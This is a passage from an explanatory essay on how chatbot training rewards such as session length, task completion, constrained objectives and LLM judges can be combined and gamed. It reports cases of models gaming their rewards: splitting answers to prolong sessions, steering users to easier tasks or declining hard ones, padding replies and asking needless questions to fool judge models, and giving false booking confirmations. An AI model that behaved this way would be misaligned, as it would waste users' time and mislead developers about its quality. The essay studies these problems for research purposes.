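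Chatbots can also influence surveys by talking to the person who is about to answer. A chatbot can detect that a user is disappointed and apologise warmly just before the rating screen appears, which a video can't do.

### Counting finished tasks

For the visa question, the most natural target is whether the user got the right six documents. Splitting the answer over six turns would lower this score because some users would leave before the end. Unlike a satisfaction survey, this measure doesn't reward flattery.

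Task completion works best as a target when something outside the conversation can confirm the result. For example, a developer can check whether a restaurant has the booking, or use software to run a program and see whether it works. Such checks can be almost immediate. Without an outside check, a developer has to rely on the user, the transcript or the chatbot's own account, all of which can be wrong. False booking confirmations fooled Williams and colleagues' simulated users, and they could also fool a language model judging only the transcript.

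Even an accurate check of whether a task was finished can create bad incentives if the chatbot influences what counts as the task. It could steer someone with a complicated immigration problem towards a simple question about passport photos, answer that correctly and record a success. A system that can decline requests could improve its completion rate by declining the difficult ones, unless developers count declined requests as failures.

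Many conversations have no task to complete. Among Zo's interested users, 31% came mainly to chat and 9% for companionship, while only 12% mainly wanted its games and other skills. A ghost story has an ending, but reaching it doesn't make the story good, and grieving or practising Spanish has no obvious end point.

One solution is to ask people what they want at the start. Participants in the Ash pilot named their three main personal goals and reported their progress six weeks later. About a third said they had fully achieved their goals, another 62% said they had made progress, and fewer than 5% reported no progress.

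These figures are much better than the symptom trajectories, in which more than half of participants were non-responders. The two results cover somewhat different groups and periods, and people can make progress on a goal without becoming less depressed. But a developer could call the same app a success for nearly everyone or a disappointment for most, depending on the measure they chose.

### What developers say they optimise

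In a post titled *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (4 August 2025), OpenAI rejected time spent as its main measure of success. It puts more weight on whether people leave having done what they came to do, and says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company also announced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

But OpenAI also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. It is open about its commercial interest, saying that people whom ChatGPT helps will want to subscribe long term. Bing counted sessions for much the same reason, and the same exceptions apply here. The post doesn't say how much return visits count when the company trains a model or decides whether to release it.

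Anthropic describes its aims in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which it also uses in training. Under this document, Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friend improves their lives, not out of compulsion. Claude may let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but someone who wants to improve their own skills needs a different kind of help. The document also lists unnecessary clarifying questions in simple tasks among the faults that make Claude annoying.

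That standard is closer to what users value than any count of visits, but it is much harder to measure. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to the document. The *Eudaimonia* benchmark found engagement hooks in Claude Opus 4.6's responses, which is one sign that it sometimes falls short.

Outsiders can run tests like that one and check whether break reminders appear, but they can't see the rewards used in training or whether a company has ever rejected a more helpful model because fewer people came back to it. OpenAI publishes data on ChatGPT use by region, age group and type of task through a project called Signals, but these data don't show what its developers reward. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Know More About How AI Is Affecting Mental Health* blames deliberate secrecy by large technology companies for much of the public's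 ignorance about chatbots' psychological effects.

Meta's researchers have published the results of A/B tests on successive versions of its social chatbot, including one that failed. Outsiders therefore know more about how Meta pursues engagement than about how OpenAI and Anthropic avoid pursuing it.

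## Rewarding attention only when quality holds

Every target discussed so far misses something, so a developer might try combining two of them. The developer could reward a chatbot for holding people's attention, but only while it serves them well. Whether this works depends on how the developer combines the measures.

### Eight ways to score the same answer

In the six-piece example, where users continue after each turn with probability 0.9, session length and completion lie on a straight line:

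expected length = 10 − 9 × completion

Each percentage point of completion that the chatbot gives up adds 0.09 turns. Here is how three ways of answering score under eight different rewards:

| Reward | All six at once | Two per turn | One per turn | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 | 2.71 | 4.69 | One per turn |
| Length + 5 × completion | 6 | 6.76 | 7.64 | One per turn |
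| Length + 12 × completion | 13 | 12.43 | 11.77 | All at once |
| Length, if at least 80% of users finish | 1 | 2.71 | Ruled out | Two per turn |
| Length, counting only sessions where the user finishes | 1 | 2.43 | 3.54 | One per turn |
| Length, counting at most three turns | 1 | 2.71 | 2.71 | Either way of splitting |
| 1 if the user finishes, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.59 | All at once |
| Pieces received | 6 | 5.42 | 4.69 | All at once |

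A weighted sum that adds w × completion to the length gives a reward of 10 + (w − 9) × completion. The chatbot splits the answer as finely as it can if w is below 9, and gives the whole list at once if w is above 9. A developer who raises w gradually to find a compromise will therefore see no change until w passes 9, when the behavior switches abruptly.

The switching point is p/(1 − p), the same as the earlier threshold for the value of future visits, so it is 1 for impatient users, who continue with probability 0.5. With w = 5, a chatbot that could tell the two groups apart would give impatient users the whole list and make patient users ask for it piece by piece. Real trade-offs are rarely linear, and if further splitting added less and less length for each point of completion lost, some weights would favour a middle option.

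A developer can instead set a floor, or minimum completion rate, and maximise session length subject to it. With a floor of 80%, the chatbot gives two pieces per turn and 81% of users finish. It could have let every user finish, but the failures that the floor permits allow it to gain 1.71 turns. Raising the floor helps, but a real floor has to allow for people who leave for unrelated reasons, such as catching a bus. If fewer people leave this way than the floor allows for, the chatbot can fail other users and still meet it.

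A floor that applies only on average is weaker still. The chatbot can give 51% of users the full answer and the other 49% one piece per turn, for an average completion rate of 80% and an average length of 2.8 turns. It can get the same averages by giving 80% of users the full answer immediately and never giving the rest the last piece. The developer would notice the difference only by checking completion rates for separate groups of users.

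A **gate** gives a reward only if a session passes a test. Rewarding length only when the user finishes still favours giving one piece per turn, because the sessions that finish are six times as long. Han and colleagues suggest crediting hearts only when a response is also helpful, which avoids this problem because it scores one response at a time.

A gate works better here if passing it earns a fixed reward. *MUA-RL* (2025), which trains agents to use software tools while talking to a user, gives a reward of 1 if the agent completes the whole task and 0 otherwise, so an agent gets no partial credit for correctly formatted steps that don't solve the problem. But a fixed reward doesn't favor finishing immediately over finishing in twelve turns, and it can't reward a wonderful ghost story more than a dull one that reaches its ending.

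A **cap** of three turns removes the reward for splitting an answer across more than three turns, but still rewards splitting it across two or three. Caps are more useful against extreme sessions. In the earlier example, keeping 2% of users talking for 500 turns almost doubled the average session length. If all other sessions last exactly ten turns, counting at most 30 turns per session limits the average to 10.4. However, the reward then also ignores anything good that happens after turn 30.

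A reward for delivered value counts the pieces that users receive. It favours the full answer without penalising long conversations that people want. If each instalment of a ghost story counts as one piece, a reader who enjoys twelve adds 12 to the reward. Five turns of small talk followed by the visa list add only 3.54.

This is the best reward in the table, but also the hardest to measure. Someone has to decide what counts as a piece, and a chatbot could raise its score by adding documents the consulate doesn't require.

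### Letting training adjust the weight

Developers don't have to choose w by hand. Constrained reinforcement learning maximises one reward while requiring minimum values for others. A common method uses a Lagrangian, which adds each requirement to the objective with an adjustable weight called a multiplier. For the 80% floor, the objective is

length + μ × (completion − 0.8),

and after each round of training the multiplier μ changes to

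max(0, μ + η × (0.8 − completion)),

where η sets the size of the adjustment. If too few users finish, μ rises and completion counts for more. If completion is comfortably above the floor, μ falls.

Suppose μ starts at 8.5, η is 5, and the chatbot adapts fully in each round. Because μ is below 9, the chatbot gives one piece per turn and only 59% of users finish. μ then rises to 9.55, so the chatbot switches to full answers and everyone finishes. μ then falls to 8.55, and the chatbot goes back to one piece per turn. Over many rounds it gives full answers 51% of the time, which meets the floor on average. But which version the developer releases depends on when training stops.

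This is a general weakness of the method. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2024), on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues note that the method's guarantees cover the average over training, not the final policy. They add that the best policy under a constraint may have to choose at random, as in the 51–49 mixture. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) develops a version in which the final policy converges. That would stop the swings, but a floor on the average would still permit the mixture.

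Moskovitz and colleagues used constraints mainly to stop a model from optimizing a reward too far. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using two automatic rewards. One measured how closely the wording matched a real person's reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. For each reward, they looked for the "proxy point", the score beyond which other measures of text quality began to fall.

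They then trained the model to reach those scores while staying as close as possible to its original behaviour. This gave better results than maximising a fixed weighted sum, and the quality held up better when training ran three times as long. Setting the targets 10% higher or lower made the results worse. Because the rewards were correlated, the best targets for the two together differed from the best target for each alone.

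A developer could treat session length the same way, training the chatbot to extend sessions only to the length at which users benefit most. In the earlier example where moreish content was also more enjoyable, that length would be 6.2 items instead of 14.5. Meta's 65% ceiling on its win rate is a similar limit.

Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right point requires some access to the true goal. They used a small model and automatic measures of vocabulary and diversity instead of human ratings, so the experiment shows that the method can control a known proxy, but not that people would prefer the resulting conversations.

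### Watch time with floors

The closest large-scale test of rewarding attention under constraints comes from video. Cai, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation*, wanted to maximise watch time on a popular short-video platform without losing too many likes, shares and other interactions. They wrote the problem as

maximise watch time, subject to each interaction staying above its own minimum.

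People watch every video for some length of time but seldom react to one. In a public dataset, users pressed "like" on 1.6% of videos and "hate" on 0.05%. When a recommender learns from one combined score, watch time can outweigh the rarer reactions. Compared with imitating past recommendations, a method that added the signals with fixed weights increased watch time by 1.7% in an offline test, but it also increased "hate" responses by 28%. Predicting each signal separately before combining them reduced "hate" responses by 8% instead.

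A chatbot developer would face the same imbalance, because every session has a turn count but few users complain.

Cai and colleagues' own method has two stages. It first trains a separate policy to maximise each kind of interaction. It then trains the main policy to maximise watch time, while discouraging it from straying far from the others. They compared this with two alternatives on live users, measuring changes from the platform's existing system:

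| Method | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weighted sum | +0.31% | −0.71% | +0.15% | −1.31% |
| Interactions only | +0.12% | +5.01% | +1.95% | −0.10% |
| Two-stage method | +0.38% | +3.38% | +1.73% | −0.62% |

The two-stage method beat the weighted sum on every measure. Compared with training on interactions alone, it did about a quarter of a percentage point better on watch time and 1.6 points worse on shares. Training on interactions alone also raised watch time, which suggests that attention and interactions can improve together.

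In offline tests, watch time fell as a higher multiplier strengthened the constraint. The interactions that the constraint was supposed to protect were best at a moderate setting and worse at both extremes. Cai and colleagues thought that very strong constraints interfered with learning.

The method also replaces the floors with a preference for staying close to other policies, so it doesn't guarantee any minimum. The live test covered only a single day, and comments fell slightly below the existing system's level, though by less than the 1% that the researchers considered significant. Shares and downloads are also forms of engagement, so a video can do well on all of these measures and still leave viewers regretting the time they spent watching.

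### Charging for the user's time

Other researchers have gone in the opposite direction and made the user's time a cost. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, wanted a chatbot that would ask useful questions instead of guessing what people meant. To score a response, they had a simulated user continue the conversation for a few turns, then averaged the following reward over the possible continuations:

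reward = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

The penalty applies to every token the user reads or writes, and λ sets its size per token. Another language model scores interactivity from 0 to 1. A question can therefore receive a high reward, even though it answers nothing yet, if it leads to a better result with less reading.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on three kinds of task with this reward. The following results are for their version that kept learning from new simulated conversations:

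| Task | Task score before | Task score after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a document | 32.2 | 36.8 | 2,490 | 2,000 |
| Writing code | 9.3 | 13.0 | 1,590 | 1,310 |
| Solving maths problems | 11.0 | 16.5 | 3,400 | 2,370 |

The task scores measure similarity to a target article, the percentage of programs that passed their tests, and the percentage of correct answers. The trained model did better on every task while giving users less to read. Prompting the original model to ask questions also helped, but less, and the prompted model sometimes asked for information it already had.

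In a study with 201 people, the trained model increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent writing a document by 10.4%. This is good evidence that a chatbot can become more engaging and less time-consuming at once. But participants had to continue for at least eight turns, so the study can't show whether they would have preferred a shorter conversation.

Training also led to more unnecessary clarifying questions. In a separate test, the model's rate of requesting clarification rose from 16% to 53% on ambiguous questions, but also from 10% to 28% on clear ones. The reward may have contributed. Suppose it deducts one point per 1,000 tokens, and splitting the visa list adds 180 tokens, a deduction of 0.18 points. If the judge scores the longer exchange 0.2 points higher on interactivity, splitting the list increases the total reward, as long as the simulated user doesn't quit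 before the end.

The cap on the token penalty gives the system another way to game the objective. It keeps the penalty from overwhelming the other two terms, but once a conversation reaches the cap, more padding brings no further penalty. Capping a reward for length, by contrast, discourages endless sessions.

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, trained a model that was much better at recognising when a question was unnecessary. They took real requests to a commercial assistant and removed some of the details, so that they knew exactly what was missing. The reward for a whole conversation was

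answer coverage − λ × number of questions,

where coverage is high if the answer includes what the user wanted and few unsupported assumptions. Each question also earned a bonus for the missing details it uncovered, up to a limit. A question that uncovered nothing earned no bonus and still incurred the charge.

Before training, Qwen3.5-27B asked clarifying questions on only 2% of vague requests. After training, it asked them on 88% to 91% of vague requests but only 5% of complete ones. Prompting the original model to ask more questions raised its rate on complete requests to 43%. Training also improved coverage for both kinds of request, including an increase from 0.58 to 0.74 on complete ones.

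The simulated users in this test always cooperated when the model asked a relevant question. Real people may not know the answer, may change their minds, or may tire of questions. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a model trained to gather information could ask for personal details it doesn't need. They recommend auditing sensitive questions and giving users a clear way to decline.

In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) scored agents' questions by how much effort they required from the user. The agents mainly worked on software problems and research questions. A session gained 0.05 points if every question was easy for the user. It lost 0.1 points for each question that the user had to think about but couldn't answer, and 0.5 for each one that required extra work, such as inspecting code. Without these penalties, the agent asked more and more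 questions of these two kinds as training went on.

Training an agent on user effort and users' stated preferences as well as task success lowered its performance only slightly. It scored 56.3 on finding the parts of a program that needed changing, compared with 56.8 for an agent trained only on task success. Its sessions required little effort from users 76% of the time, compared with 42% for the agent trained only on task success.

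The trained agent did less well with real users than with simulated ones. In a study, 33 programmers gave it an overall rating of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the original model, and thought it asked about the right number of questions in 79% of sessions. But it asked more high-effort questions than the models it was compared with, and some participants complained of excessive or generic questions. Sun and colleagues attributed this partly to differences between simulated and real estimates of effort.

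Penalising time spent suits the visa applicant better than the reader of the ghost story, who wants to spend time reading. A developer could penalise only turns that add nothing the user wants, but would then need a way to recognise those turns.

### When the quality judge becomes the target

Most of these designs use a model to judge quality, and a chatbot can learn to exploit that model just as it can exploit a prediction of session length. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) saw this happen in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, when they trained a small language model to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation. A second model compared each prediction with the person's actual words and gave up to one point for similar meaning and one for including all the information.

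The judge's scores climbed throughout training, to about 1.4 out of 2 for a model that answered directly and 1.8 for one that reasoned first. Two people then compared the models' lines with the real ones, without knowing which was which. The model had won 36.5% of these comparisons before training, but neither version won any afterward.

The models had learned to write very long replies, confirm details that nobody had questioned, ask needless clarifying questions and repeat recent lines verbatim. Some put several possible replies in parentheses, presumably to raise the chance that one would match. Their training had not rewarded longer conversations, yet they produced much of the same filler. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) gives similar examples from models that exploited a reward model, including a long-winded answer about Christmas that ends by inviting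 more questions.

Gandhi and colleagues tried filtering out the simpler tricks and adding a reward based on length, but the models found other ways to exploit the judge. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge, was harder to fool. The researchers didn't train with it because of its cost and rate limits, so it is unclear how long it would have stayed hard to fool.

The cheap judge had passed a reasonable check. Its scores correlated above 0.5 with those of Claude Opus 4.5 on both qualities, and Claude's scores correlated above 0.5 with people's. But the researchers measured these correlations before any model had trained against the judge, so the results have the same limitation as the Alexa Prize correlation.

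Removing the judge and training the model directly on what people had said worked. The model won 47% of comparisons, or nearly 50% if it also learned to reason first. This method suits imitating people, but it is less useful to a developer who wants a chatbot to give better answers than the ones in its logs.

### Updating the penalties during training

If a chatbot keeps finding new tricks, developers can keep looking for them. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing. Every five training steps, a separate language model read 32 recent responses, looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favour, and proposed at most one new penalty. A smaller model then checked every response against the current list. The reward became

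reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered.

Without the penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the score on an outside test of counselling quality peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. About 60% of replies came to start with "Okay", and many ended with a question offering two options. In creative writing, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic". With the penalties, the counselling score peaked at 3.92 and finished at 3.80.

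Two other remedies failed when used alone. Training on several turns of conversation let the reward model take earlier replies into account, but the chatbot still exploited the reward model. The researchers also retrained the reward model on about 15,000 extra comparisons that illustrated the bad habits, but the chatbot then developed mostly different ones.

GLM 5.2 judged the outside test and also wrote the penalties, which could favour the new method. With a different judge, the score of the model trained without penalties still fell from 3.85 to 3.54, so at least the failure doesn't depend on using GLM 5.2 as the judge.

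Evolving penalties also respond only to patterns that have already appeared in several responses. They would probably catch a teaser at the end of every reply sooner than a manipulative tactic that the chatbot uses on only 2% of users. In a sample of 32 responses to different users, there is a 52% chance that none went to a user in that group.

### Checks outside the reward

A developer can keep some measures of quality out of training and use them only to decide whether a finished version is good enough. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends human judgements not used in training, along with safety tests and deliberately difficult prompts.

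**A held-out judge** is the cheapest of these checks. It assesses only occasional versions of the system, so a developer can afford a stronger model than for a judge that scores every training response. But it becomes less independent the more it is used. Releasing whichever of 100 versions it scores highest is a form of best-of-N selection, so the winner may have won partly because of the judge's mistakes. A held-out judge may also share the training judge's weakness for long, eager answers, in which case agreement between the two is little evidence of quality.

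Human audits can catch mistakes that models share, but they are slow and expensive. If 80% of users finish their task, estimating that rate to within two percentage points takes about 1,540 randomly chosen conversations. Wu and colleagues paid people $10 per conversation, and at that rate one audit would cost $15,400. Checking several groups of users separately would cost several times as much, but a single average could hide the fact that the system serves half of them badly.

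People can also disagree about quality. Baldo and colleagues cite research in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when rating chatbots' responses, even with a shared rubric. Checking for a missing visa document is much easier than judging whether counselling is good.

**Easy exits**, which let users leave with one tap and no objection from the chatbot, make session length better evidence that users want to stay. Developers can also stop counting turns once the user says goodbye. The extra messages that the teaser drew in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment would then add nothing to the reward.

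This costs little to build, though the company may lose some engagement, and the reward will leave out a few conversations that people were happy to resume. The chatbot can also still use teasers before the goodbye. In the six-piece example, if an easier exit lowered p from 0.9 to 0.5, giving one piece per turn would add 0.97 turns instead of 3.69. The chatbot would gain less from splitting the answer, but if it still did, only 3% of users would get all six documents.
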